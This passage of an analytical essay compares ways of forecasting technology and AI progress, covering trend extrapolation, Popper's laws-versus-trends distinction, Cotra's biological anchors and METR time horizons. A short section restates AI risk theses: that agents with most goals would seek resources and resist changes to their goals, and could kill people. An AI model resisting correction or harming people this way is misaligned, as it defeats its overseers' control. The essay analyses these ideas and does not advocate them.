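Anyone can check this sort of reasoning. Blast radius grows with the cube root of a bomb's energy, so a 100-megaton blast reaches only about 4.6 times as far as a one-megaton blast. One megaton wrecks houses out to four or five miles, so Shapira's 100-megaton bomb would wreck them out to roughly 20. His figure of 300 miles looks far too large for the blast alone, but the correction also comes from physics, so it supports his case.

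Shapira then asks how a forecaster knows when a trend applies. He suspects that people work through the mechanism first and bring in the trend only if the two roughly agree. If the two disagree, people decide that the case is a freak event and that the trend never covered such cases.

Hanson replied in the comments that Shapira calls it arbitrary to estimate rates from history but offers no other basis for estimating them. That is a fair answer, because the bomb is an easy case where physicists have a theory of explosions and have tested it against real ones. For AI, Shapira relies on the belief that designs able to plan their way to almost any outcome are possible and fairly simple, so the path to the first one may be short. No experiment supports that belief the way bomb tests support the cube-root rule.

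### Forecasts from mechanisms fail too

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser, believed that the computers of the early 1970s were already powerful enough for human-level AI. He joked that the field lacked only "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Those machines ran at about a million operations per second, a ten-millionth of Moravec's later estimate for the brain. According to a 2016 history of AI forecasts by Open Philanthropy, McCarthy had founded a project at Stanford in 1963 that aimed to build a fully intelligent machine within a decade. The history also quotes an account of early researchers who thought that whoever understood great chess playing would understand the core of human thought. Engineers later built superhuman chess programs that could do nothing else. These theories about what produces intelligence did worse than Moravec's graph of computing costs.

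Yudkowsky's own record is mixed. In 1999, as a teenager, he called 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to surpass humans, as he notes himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. In the same essay he doubted that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each input, would succeed. DeepSeek and other developers have since built leading models that way. He also suspected that the GPT architecture would stop improving at about the level of GPT-4, but he meant the exact architecture and training techniques of 2021, so later models aren't a clean test of his guess.

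He was right about the direction of the error, though. In an imagined dialogue, he said that the dates in Ajeya Cotra's forecast, which extrapolated compute to a median of 2050, were too late. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) agrees that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible.

Yudkowsky gives critics few other predictions to score. He thinks naming particular years is harmful and has admitted only that his median date seems to fall well before 2050. In 2013 he conceded that his model of growth made "only vague qualitative predictions". Christiano objects that anyone who calls a forecasting method useless should compare it with another, and Yudkowsky doesn't offer one that produces dates.

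Hanson worries more generally that people can invent new mechanisms far too easily. He wants them to show that an idea works on familiar cases before they apply it to distant ones. Psychologists have found a similar problem on a small scale. When people imagine in detail when, where and how they will do their Christmas shopping, their estimates of when they will finish get more optimistic and less accurate. They do better if they just recall when they finished last year.

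Yudkowsky accepts the result for shopping, because this Christmas is much like the last. But he points out that everyone who looks for a precedent for AI finds a different one. Kurzweil picks Moore's law, Hanson picks the farming and industrial revolutions, and an online critic picked past beliefs that a new world was coming, none of which came true. People who disagree about mechanisms can check the proposed causes, but he doesn't know how to settle a dispute between two precedents.

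In practice both camps extrapolate. In the 2021 debate Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. Christiano expected a period of much faster growth first, but only once AI contributed a large share of output. Both predicted ordinary growth until then, so another year of it doesn't favor either view. Yudkowsky had a causal reason for trusting this trend. He argued that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and that the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so better AI would change little until it could get around the bureaucracy.

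### Hazard claims for any technique

Some claims about AI risk are meant to hold whatever techniques are used to build AI. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* lists several. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with a high level of intelligence. Yudkowsky argues that if a machine can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, then someone can build a paperclip-seeking agent by connecting its answers to motors. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with most kinds of goals will want things that help achieve them, such as matter, energy and protection against changes to those goals. An AI could therefore harm people without wanting to.

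Both theses assume an agent, meaning a system that prefers some outcomes and acts to bring them about. Hanson objects that the feared scenario requires a full agent, not just a tool. Shapira answers that a superintelligent system would contain an agent-like part even if it didn't look like an agent, and that a small modification would turn it into one. Shapira's answer is a claim about mechanism, and whether it is true could depend on the training method.

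The theses are also weaker than they sound. Orthogonality concerns which minds are possible, and gives no probability that a particular training method will produce a dangerous one. Instrumental convergence covers "most" goals, but developers don't pick goals at random, so it matters which goals training tends to instill. Yudkowsky grants that some agents would not try to increase their abilities as fast as possible, though he expects that restraint to be hard to build into an AI's preferences.

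Another thesis on his list, that an AI could improve itself very quickly, depends much more on technique. It assumes high returns on each round of improvement, and his evidence on returns is mixed. Chess programs, for example, need exponentially more computing power for steady gains in playing strength. He treats the shape of the returns curve for AI as an open problem.

None of these theses includes a hazard threshold. An agent with a bad goal is harmless while it is weak, so predicting when it will become dangerous requires estimating how fast its abilities are growing, which usually means going back to a trend.

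## The case for trusting a trend only under stated conditions

Forecasters in the third group name the conditions that sustain a trend and extend it for as long as they expect those conditions to last. This takes less knowledge than fully explaining the mechanism. For example, someone can know that progress in chips depends on companies having money for new factories without knowing which chip design will come next.

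### Popper on laws and trends

This position rests on the distinction between laws and trends that the philosopher Karl Popper drew in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against the idea that history follows fixed laws towards a particular end. A law applies everywhere, while a trend is a fact about one stretch of history. Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* reprints his example of a thread that breaks. To explain the break, we need a law (thread of this kind breaks under more than one pound) and initial conditions (this is thread of that kind, and someone hung two pounds on it). If nobody hangs the weight, the law is still true but the thread holds.

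Trends depend on conditions. Marx saw a trend for means of production, such as factories and machines, to accumulate. Popper replied that this trend would be unlikely to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. He thought the historicists' central mistake was to forget such conditions and treat trends as laws. He named technical progress as one of the trends that encourage this mistake. He advised people to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a trend would disappear.

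Popper accepted that some long-range predictions work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains, he thought scientists make them by combining a conditional prediction (if X happens, Y will follow) with evidence that X will happen. Astronomers can predict eclipses this way because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself, so the conditions hardly change. Society, however, keeps changing, and its history happens only once. Popper compared the historicist to someone who watches a single caterpillar carefully and still can't predict that it will turn into a butterfly.

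Epoch AI's 2022 projection has roughly the form Popper wanted. The compute used to train the largest AI models had been doubling every six months since about 2010, up from about every 20 months before that. But spending on AI can't grow much faster than the economy for many years, so the fast trend can last only if computing keeps getting cheaper. If the cost takes 12 years to fall tenfold, the fast trend has about 8 more years. If it takes 7 years, the trend has about 12, and if it takes 4, about 18. The last two estimates include some gains from specialized chips. Epoch AI weighted the three cases at 75%, 20% and 5%, for an average of a little over nine years, and assumed that growth would then return to its older, slower rate. Anyone who follows chip prices can see which case is coming true and revise the date.

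Popper also argued more broadly that nobody can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge affects history and no society can predict scientifically what it will know in future. Moore's prediction of component counts ten years ahead doesn't contradict this, since he predicted only how many components a chip would have, not what engineers would discover in order to fit them in. Popper's argument applies to the content of discoveries. The dangers of a new technique often depend on that content, so the argument is stronger against predicting hazards than against predicting growth.

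### Steel on extrapolating to a new case

A forecaster who wants to know whether an old pattern will hold for a new technique has a problem familiar to biologists. Biologists can't feed people a suspected poison, so they feed it to rats and then have to decide whether the result applies to humans. The philosopher Daniel Steel studied this kind of inference in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

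The simplest rule, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is reason to think it doesn't. Trott points out that this rule makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they then know of no relevant differences.

Researchers could instead require the mechanism to be the same in both species. But to check this, they would have to learn so much about how the poison works in humans that they would no longer need the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

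His answer is comparative process tracing. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the animal. Then they compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in a way that matters. They can save further work by choosing a late stage that every effect has to pass through. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, represents the chain from a poison C to a cancer Y as

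C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

If exposure to C changes E in humans as it does in rats, no difference between the species at stages X, A, Z or B is large enough to block the effect on E, so researchers don't have to examine those stages one by one. They still need some reason to think that E leads to Y in both species.

Steel's main example is aflatoxins, poisons from mold on food. They cause liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People who had eaten them also got more liver cancer, but many of those people had hepatitis B, which causes it too. So researchers compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice made the poison harmless very efficiently, while rats and humans did not. In rats' livers, the remaining poison bound to DNA and caused a characteristic mutation, which also appeared in human cells in the laboratory.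 Without having to give anyone the poison, the researchers concluded that rats were the better guide to humans.

The human cells had more of this DNA damage than the rats did, so the effect in rats might be a rough minimum for humans. Trott adds that a fair test would compare human and rat cells both grown in a dish.

Khosrowi objects that Steel's example is unusually favorable because people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer. Policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something nobody has tried yet. Suppose free bed nets reduced malaria in one country and a charity wants to know whether they would work in another, where people might use them as fishing nets. Until someone hands out nets there, no statistics can show how people use them. The charity could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask people how they would use a net, though their answers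 might be unreliable.

Forecasting the dangers of a training method that nobody has used yet is like the bed net case. Once a developer has trained even a small model with the new method, researchers can examine that model, much as biologists examined human cells in a dish. Steel's approach should therefore be more useful just after a paradigm shift than before one.

Even a careful comparison can go out of date if people act on it, a problem known as the Lucas critique. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first rich and poor both gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly to plant the second crop, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring their neighbors. The laborers lost wages, and the landowners no longer had a reason to keep them loyal with feasts and lenient rents.

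### Armstrong's counterfactual test

Steel's method requires at least partial knowledge of the mechanism. For trends that nobody can explain, Stuart Armstrong proposed a test based on imagined histories (Armstrong, *Counterfactual resiliency test for non-causal models*, 2012). Suppose a model uses past trends T to make a prediction P about an outcome O. Armstrong looks for a realistic change to history that would alter T, and therefore P, without affecting O, or one that would alter O without affecting T. If either is easy to find, the trends are probably a poor guide to the outcome.

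He thinks Hanson's growth modes are an unreliable guide to the next jump in growth, because the economic history behind them and the difficulty of the technology could each change without the other. Hanson expects the jump to come from AI or from computer copies of human brains. If more species had been suited to domestication, people might have started farming much earlier. That would change the dates behind Hanson's prediction, but it has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to copy a brain. If humans were instead descended from a hibernating species, their brains might be easy to preserve and slice for copying, and people might have made working copies by the 1960s or 1970s with the same economic history.

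Kurzweil's law fails for similar reasons. Its full version extends back through the evolution of life, so Armstrong can cite climate change, asteroids or the early extinction of humans as events that could have disrupted it.

Moore's law does much better. Armstrong imagines that Intel went bankrupt, that silicon was scarce, or that nobody discovered photolithography, the technique of printing circuits with light. He can't show that any of these would clearly have stopped the trend.

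One commenter complained that Armstrong had tested Moore's law less harshly than Kurzweil's, arguing that Moore's law would have ended if an asteroid had killed half of humanity in 1985 or if the whole world had adopted Amish principles. Armstrong replied that he had used only the kinds of disturbance that each model already covers. Kurzweil's law is supposed to have held through past asteroid strikes, so it should survive another. Moore's law covers a few decades that included recessions, which did not affect it. He conceded that a global communist takeover might break Moore's law, in which case the law would need the words "in a market economy".

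That is a fair reply, but a trend can still pass the test because nobody understands it, which is the weakness Trott found in simple induction. Armstrong admits that nobody really knows what causes Moore's law, and that this is why he can't think of a small change that would stop it. People know a great deal about farming and climate, so they can easily invent histories that upset Hanson's model. Another commenter's simpler explanation for the different results was that Moore's law had about 25 doublings behind it, while Hanson had four growth modes.

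Commenters also questioned the imagined histories. Armstrong suggests that the ancient Greeks, who had simple steam engines, might have had an industrial revolution. One commenter replied that steam engines became useful only with abundant coal, and another that early iron was too expensive and too weak to hold the pressure. A third doubted that an industrial revolution 2,000 years earlier would matter much, because it would shorten the farming era only from about 12,000 years to 10,000 and might move Hanson's forecast by a decade. That shift is small compared with the two-century range in Hanson's own dates for the next transition.

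Armstrong answers that such arguments are progress, because people have started to discuss causes. To explain why the Greeks couldn't have industrialized, Hanson's defenders have to name conditions that his model leaves out. The test is too subjective to show that a trend is safe to extend, but it is a practical way to follow Popper's advice and look for the conditions that would end the trend.

### The biological anchors forecast

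The best-known conditional AI forecast is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, usually called "biological anchors". She estimated when somebody could afford to train transformative AI, which Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, defines as AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future". Her estimate assumes that spending, algorithms and the price of computing all develop roughly as usual.

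The forecast has four parts:

- S, the amount a developer will spend on its largest training run;
- p, the price of one operation;
- A, the gain in efficiency from better algorithms since 2020;
- R, the compute required with the algorithms of 2020.

The predicted date is the first year t in which

(S(t) / p(t)) × A(t) ≥ R

These are Yudkowsky's three factors with available compute split into spending and price. Unlike him, Cotra put numbers on all of them.

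To estimate R, Cotra used several comparisons with biology, or "anchors". Some start from the computing power of the human brain and vary with how far ahead the AI must plan, from seconds to years. Another adds up the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She combined these into a weighted average. Epoch AI puts the median of her anchors at about 10³⁴ operations. GPT-3, the most advanced model at the time, took about 10²³ to train. The report estimated a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

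Six years later, Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviewed the forecast using a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared Tom Davidson's updated version of the model with Epoch AI's figures, mostly from 2020 to 2025. Cotra and Davidson had expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

They were close on spending and price, but they ignored that developers were also training each model for longer, so physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year instead of the 2.8-fold their other figures imply. Their main error was putting algorithmic progress at 30% a year when it was about 200%, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

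If transformative AI requires 10¹² times the effective compute of 2020, and effective compute grows by a constant factor of g each year, the wait from 2020 is 12 / log₁₀(g) years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Wait |
| --- | --- |
| 3.6-fold (as forecast) | 22 years |
| 4.7-fold (physical compute corrected) | 18 years |
| 8.3-fold (algorithmic progress corrected) | 13 years |
| 10.7-fold (both corrected) | 12 years |

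These waits are only an illustration, since Cotra used a range of requirements. Using Epoch AI's more recent estimate of algorithmic progress, about sixfold a year, would shorten the last wait to nine years.

As with Kurzweil's estimate of the brain, errors in the requirement R matter much less, since a tenfold error moves the date by only about one or two years. Alexander reports that the estimates barely change if we drop every anchor except the human brain with a planning horizon of hours to days, although critics had concentrated on the anchors, which do look strange.

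Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on Hernandez and Brown (2020), who measured how much compute six image-recognition programs from 2012 to 2019 each needed to match AlexNet, the leading program of 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra then lowered the rate, reasoning that researchers can work directly on a simple benchmark but can't yet measure progress towards transformative AI directly, and that transformative AI might require progress on several separate problems.

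This was an extrapolation in Steel's sense, from image recognition to the most advanced AI systems. The difference between the two mattered because, as later research found, algorithmic progress can be ten times as fast on hard tasks as on easy ones, where researchers have already made most of the easy improvements. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra's adjustment made her estimate less accurate, but even without it her figure would have been far below 200%.

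Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the same weakness, though mainly in passing, while complaining that the forecast depended on Moore's law. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety group, predicted that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra thought, though he had two more years of data. He also objected that the model used single fixed values for algorithmic progress and the price of computing. The table shows that a range of 30% to 200% a year for algorithmic progress, with physical compute as Cotra expected it, gives a wait of between 13 and 22 years.

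Dividing the forecast into parts made it possible to find and correct the error. With Epoch AI's numbers, which Crox put into it, Davidson's model gave a date of 2030 for human-level AI. But dividing the forecast also caused part of the error, because Cotra had no term for longer training runs. Epoch AI's 2022 projection extended total training compute without splitting it up, so it included the length of training. Its six-month doubling time means fourfold growth a year, which is closer to the measured 3.6-fold than the 2.8-fold in Cotra's approach. Epoch AI had later data, but the closer match is still some evidence for trusting aggregate trends. A forecaster who names the conditions of a trend should also check the total against the undivided trend, in case a condition is missing.

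### Karnofsky's defense of the model

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy when it published Cotra's report, explains why he still found the method useful despite agreeing with most of the specific criticisms he had heard. Cotra estimated when one route to transformative AI would become affordable, which was to train a very large model with methods similar to those of 2020. If someone finds a cheaper route, transformative AI will arrive earlier. The date is therefore a soft upper limit, and the forecast doesn't depend on guessing which technique will succeed.

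The limit holds only if the route would work, which Yudkowsky doubted. Progress since 2020 favors Karnofsky on this point, since developers have improved AI greatly by scaling up similar methods. But that makes the size of the error harder to excuse, because the date was too late as a result of faster progress on the same route Cotra had used for her estimate. Her report also treated its median as a rough central estimate, after considering why it might be too early or too late, so readers were right to take it as a best guess.

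Someone preparing for a hazard needs to know how early it could arrive, and an upper limit doesn't help with that. Cotra's report offered some guidance. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her median dates for transformative AI as 2090 on conservative assumptions, 2050 on her best guess and 2040 on aggressive ones. The corresponding chances of it arriving by 2036 were 2%, 18% and 45%. Even the best-guess chance of 18% was enough to justify starting work on safeguards in 2020.

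## How well extrapolated trends have predicted technology

Extrapolating the undivided trend in training compute was more accurate than Cotra's itemized forecast, but that is one comparison over a few years. Researchers have tested extrapolation on dozens of technologies by hindcasting, or applying a forecasting method to old data and comparing its forecasts with what followed. Extrapolation does well in these tests, at least for costs, but partly because of how the researchers chose the technologies.

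### Moore's law against Wright's law

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, aluminum and beer. Each record covered between 10 and 39 years. They compared six formulas for predicting cost, of which the best known are

Moore's law: y = B × e^(−mt)

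Wright's law: y = B × x^(−w)

Here y is the inflation-adjusted cost of one unit, t is time in years, x is the total number of units ever produced, and B, m and w are constants fitted to each technology. Under this general version of Moore's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing.

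For each past year, the researchers fitted the formulas only to earlier data and then forecast the later years. Wright's law was the most accurate, and Moore's law was close behind. Forecast errors differed only about a tenth as much between formulas as between technologies. One formula, which used both time and production, fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it.

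They also measured how errors grow. If e is the size of the error in the base-10 logarithm of cost and h is the number of years ahead, then on average

√e ≈ a + b × h

with a between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. Taking 0.17 and 0.025, a typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty.

Moore's and Wright's laws predicted almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially. If total production x grows as x = A × e^(gt), Wright's law is equivalent to Moore's law with w = m/g, where m is the rate at which cost falls and w is the exponent in Wright's law. For example, if cost falls at 10% a year and total production grows at 30%, w is one third, and each doubling of total production cuts the cost by about 21%.

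Wright's law contains a simple mechanism, since it implies that costs would stop falling if production stopped, whereas Moore's law implies that they would keep falling. Their predictions differ only when production departs from steady growth, and annual production rarely fell much in these records. So the near tie in hindcasting doesn't show that mechanisms are unimportant. The Lucas critique applies here too, because a pattern recorded under steady conditions may not hold once a government restricts production.

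Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested Wright's law again on 51 products and technologies, this time forecasting the probabilities of a range of outcomes. The method worked reasonably well, and they again found that Wright's law often gives much the same results as a plain exponential.

### How forecast error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much a forecaster should trust an extended trend. They treat the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock. The shocks add up, so each one permanently shifts the future path of costs.

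Suppose a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error in the natural logarithm of cost is

K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes, estimated from the same record. The τ inside the last bracket comes from future shocks, and τ²/m comes from having misjudged the drift. These are equal when τ = m. Someone who extends a trend as far forward as its record goes back should therefore worry about the slope as much as about future surprises. The fraction in the middle allows for error in K and matters only for short records.

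To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on just five yearly changes. Errors grew with time as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. They added a number θ for how much of one year's shock carries over into the next, and found that 0.63 fitted best. For long records the expected squared error is then

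K² × A / (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

With θ at zero, A is just τ + τ²/m.

The main example is the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. The data cover 33 yearly changes (m = 33), with a drift of −0.10, or a fall of roughly 10% a year, and a K of 0.15. A forecast for 2030 looks 17 years ahead.

- The expected change in the logarithm is 17 × −0.10 = −1.70, which gives a median price of about $0.15.
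- τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33 = 25.8, so A is 66.2.
- The standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √(66.2/1.397) = 1.03.

The range within two standard deviations is about $0.02 to $1.18. For the price not to fall, the error would have to be at least 1.70/1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations, which has a chance of about 5%. If the forecast were based on only five yearly changes, with the same drift and noise, that chance would be at least 16%.

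The error in predicting when a quantity will cross a threshold, measured in years, is the error in its logarithm divided by the drift. For a price the trend is expected to reach in ten years, one standard deviation is about seven years for solar modules but just over two for transistors. The error is smaller for transistors, even though their prices were noisier (a K of 0.24), because they fell five times as fast. This supports Kurzweil's point that errors matter less on a steep curve.

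AI trends are steeper than anything in these data. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), METR's time horizon has grown by 1.93 a year in logarithmic terms since 2023, doubling every 131 days. DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology Farmer and Lafond studied, fell in cost by 0.84 a year on the same scale. They found that faster-improving technologies had larger random shocks, so the timing of AI trends may be less predictable than their steepness alone suggests.

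The 53 records include trend breaks, and the forecast errors reflect their effects. But forecasts improved with more years of data, at least up to 16, which suggests that slopes usually stayed stable enough for old data to be useful. Farmer and Lafond also found little evidence that extreme shocks were more common than in a bell curve. This is only weak evidence for Christiano's expectation of continuity over sudden jumps, because a yearly average cost can hide a sudden jump in what the best product can do.

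### Which technologies the tests include

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, gasoline and corn. This was reasonable for a study of improving technologies, but they judged improvement from the whole record, including the years they then tested forecasts on. A real forecaster has to choose which trends to extend before knowing which will last. The tests therefore measure how well extrapolation works for technologies that kept improving, which makes it look somewhat more reliable than it is.

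Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of unbroken data on a unit that kept the same function throughout. This excluded technologies that didn't last ten years and those whose measure had to be replaced during that time. AI benchmarks often don't meet this requirement because they soon become too easy.

About three quarters of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies are chemicals and metals. Many of the chemical records end by 1972, when the book they come from appeared. In 1973, an oil crisis sharply raised the price of the raw material for most plastics, so the data leave out a severe test of forecasts made from those trends. Farmer and Lafond got similar results when they repeated the analysis with random halves of their technologies, but this doesn't show how well the forecasts would have done in the years missing from most of the records.

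These studies are also not independent. J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all three, and the first two draw on largely the same database. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of such work at one Oxford institute. The case for extrapolating costs would be stronger if a separate group had confirmed the findings with its own data.

### Trend models and expert judgement

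Expert forecasts can be less accurate than extrapolated trends, even though experts know about designs, suppliers and regulations that a cost curve leaves out. Nuclear power is a clear example. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. The actual cost generally rose, by a factor of two or three. Extending the recorded costs, once there were enough of them, would at least have predicted the right direction.

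According to Farmer and Lafond, experts may share information, follow one another and often have an interest in the result. They still recommend using expert forecasts alongside trend models. The two methods sometimes agreed on solar power. The trend model gives about a 75% chance that modules will cost less than $0.30 per watt in 2030, and experts surveyed in 2008 gave broadly similar chances. Other experts gave much narrower ranges for the cost of solar electricity than the model gave for modules alone. Those ranges look overconfident, since the cost of electricity also depends on installation, interest rates and sunshine.

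Official forecasts of global solar power installations have been too low for years. Astral Codex Ten describes a chart of successive projections from the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's annual report. Each edition projected that yearly installations would level off, but they kept growing.

Farmer and Lafond made the opposite mistake when they extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an agency scenario in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) reports that the world had 1,852 gigawatts of panels at the end of 2024. Panels produce about a seventh of their rated power on average, so these would supply about 2.3 petawatt-hours a year, around 3% of the useful energy people consume. Output would have to grow sevenfold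 in three years for the forecast to come true.

Farmer and Lafond presented their extrapolation of production only as a rough illustration. They had tested their method for forecasting the technology's price, but they projected its spread simply by extending the past trend. They warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth. This matters for forecasting hazards because many harms depend on how widely people use a technology.

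### Trends extended too far

The airspeed record is the standard example of a trend that stopped. As engineers moved from propellers to jets, each new kind of engine took over when the last neared its limit, much as Kurzweil describes for computing. But the record has stood at about 3,500 kilometers an hour since 1976. Extending the trend from the 1960s would have led forecasters to expect far faster aircraft by now.

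Astral Codex Ten attributes the halt partly to the physical limits of the engines and partly to a lack of money and political will to develop better ones. A forecaster who followed only the record would have had no warning, but might have foreseen the halt by asking which governments would pay for the next kind of engine, and why. This favors the conditional approach over extrapolating the trend alone. It also favors it over a purely technical account, because faster flight was still physically possible.

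### Flattening announced too early

Some forecasters make the opposite error and expect a trend to flatten long before it does. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of United Nations birth rate projections, which repeatedly showed declines slowing in countries where rates kept falling. Birth rates can't fall forever, and South Korea's may have levelled off in 2025, but the projections were years too early.

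Wagenvoort offers a statistical reason for such mistakes. The standard S-curve is

Q(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where Q is the level reached at time t, L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the inflection point, when Q is half of L and growth starts to slow. Long before t₀, this is almost the same as

Q(t) ≈ L × e^(k(t − t₀))

If a logistic curve's ceiling is ten times higher and its inflection comes ln(10)/k years later, where k is the growth rate, the early part of the curve hardly changes. At a growth rate of 0.3 a year, the delay is under eight years. Early data therefore contain very little information about the ceiling, and noise largely determines the estimate of it.

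Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 S-curves with known ceilings and fitted each using only its early part. When a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the median estimate of the ceiling was 40% of the true value. The bias persisted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. A common alternative, which fits the raw numbers by least squares, had less bias but was very unstable, with the middle half of its estimates ranging from a fifth of the true ceiling to 20 times it. The simulations assume that growth follows an S-curve with a particular kind of noise, so the exact percentages may not apply to real technologies.

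Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, studied how 120 mature technologies spread, from canals to mobile phones, and found that their curves had very similar shapes. Using that shared shape, they could typically forecast a technology's later levels to within a factor of two, even decades ahead and from the point where it had reached only 5% of its final level. But while a technology is still growing, forecasters don't know its final level, so they can't tell when it has reached 5%. The study also included only technologies with a complete S-curve, so the tests provide little evidence about those that failed early. For solar energy in 2050, the method still gives a wide range, from 18 to 290 petawatt-hours a year.

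### The Wharton fit to METR's data

The same difficulty appeared in early 2026 in a dispute over METR's time horizons. METR had fitted an S-curve to its data and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared.

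An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this fit implied that time horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. At METR's recent pace of one doubling every 131 days, they would instead grow about sixfold by May 2026. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR's chart still showed exponential growth through that month, where it ended with Claude Mythos.

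The fit went wrong partly because of how Ge and colleagues at Wharton measured error. METR fits its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a twofold miss counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues minimized squared errors in the horizons themselves, so a ten-minute error counted the same for GPT-4, whose horizon is about 4 minutes, as for a model with a horizon of hours. As a result, the last few models largely determined the curve, and a few points can easily suggest a bend. Their S-curve had a much smaller average squared error than METR's exponential (27 against 340), but they acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because the two curves were fitted to minimize different measures of error.

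Ge and colleagues were also more cautious than their critics suggest. They said they wanted to show that the case for continued exponential growth was fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast, and they called such growth plausible. Their more detailed model multiplies two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. It puts the inflection point for reasoning in June 2026, which data ending in May can't refute. The model also implies that exponential growth will end unless developers find new breakthroughs. That claim is about what drives the growth, so fitting curves to the data can't settle it.

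Part of the earlier growth in METR's time horizons reflects the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. An AI's horizon can therefore rise from 3 minutes to 30 with much less improvement than it needs to rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. This doesn't support the Wharton fit, because that dispute was about horizons of hours, where difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time.

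### Costs, performance and harm

Most of these tests use unit prices, and the rest use how widely a technology has spread, the speed of aircraft or the length of the tasks an AI can finish. None of them measures whether a trend predicted harm.

An excellent forecast of coal's price would not have predicted the harm coal caused. Farmer and Lafond found that its inflation-adjusted price has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years, with no long-term trend. Over the same period, people burned vastly more coal, which warmed the climate.

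Climate scientists rely on the Keeling Curve, the record of carbon dioxide in the air since 1958. Nguyen and Fithian mention that people have compared METR's chart of AI time horizons to it, as a warning that could guide policy. But carbon dioxide causes warming, and before the record began, physicists had already worked out roughly how much warming to expect from a given amount. Nobody has a similar way to calculate how much harm to expect from an AI with a given time horizon.

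## Why some trends outlast the techniques beneath them

Extrapolation did well in those tests mostly because slopes stayed roughly the same for years. To rely on a slope when the technique changes, a forecaster has to know what keeps it steady. Researchers and industry insiders have proposed four main causes for Moore's law: new techniques that replace exhausted ones, a target shared by the whole industry, growing research budgets, and the averaging of many small improvements.

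### Successive S-curves

On Kurzweil's account, computing kept improving because engineers moved to a new method whenever the old one neared its limit. Suppose that each technique's ceiling is r times as high as the last one's, and that a new technique takes over every T years. The overall doubling time is then

T / log₂(r)

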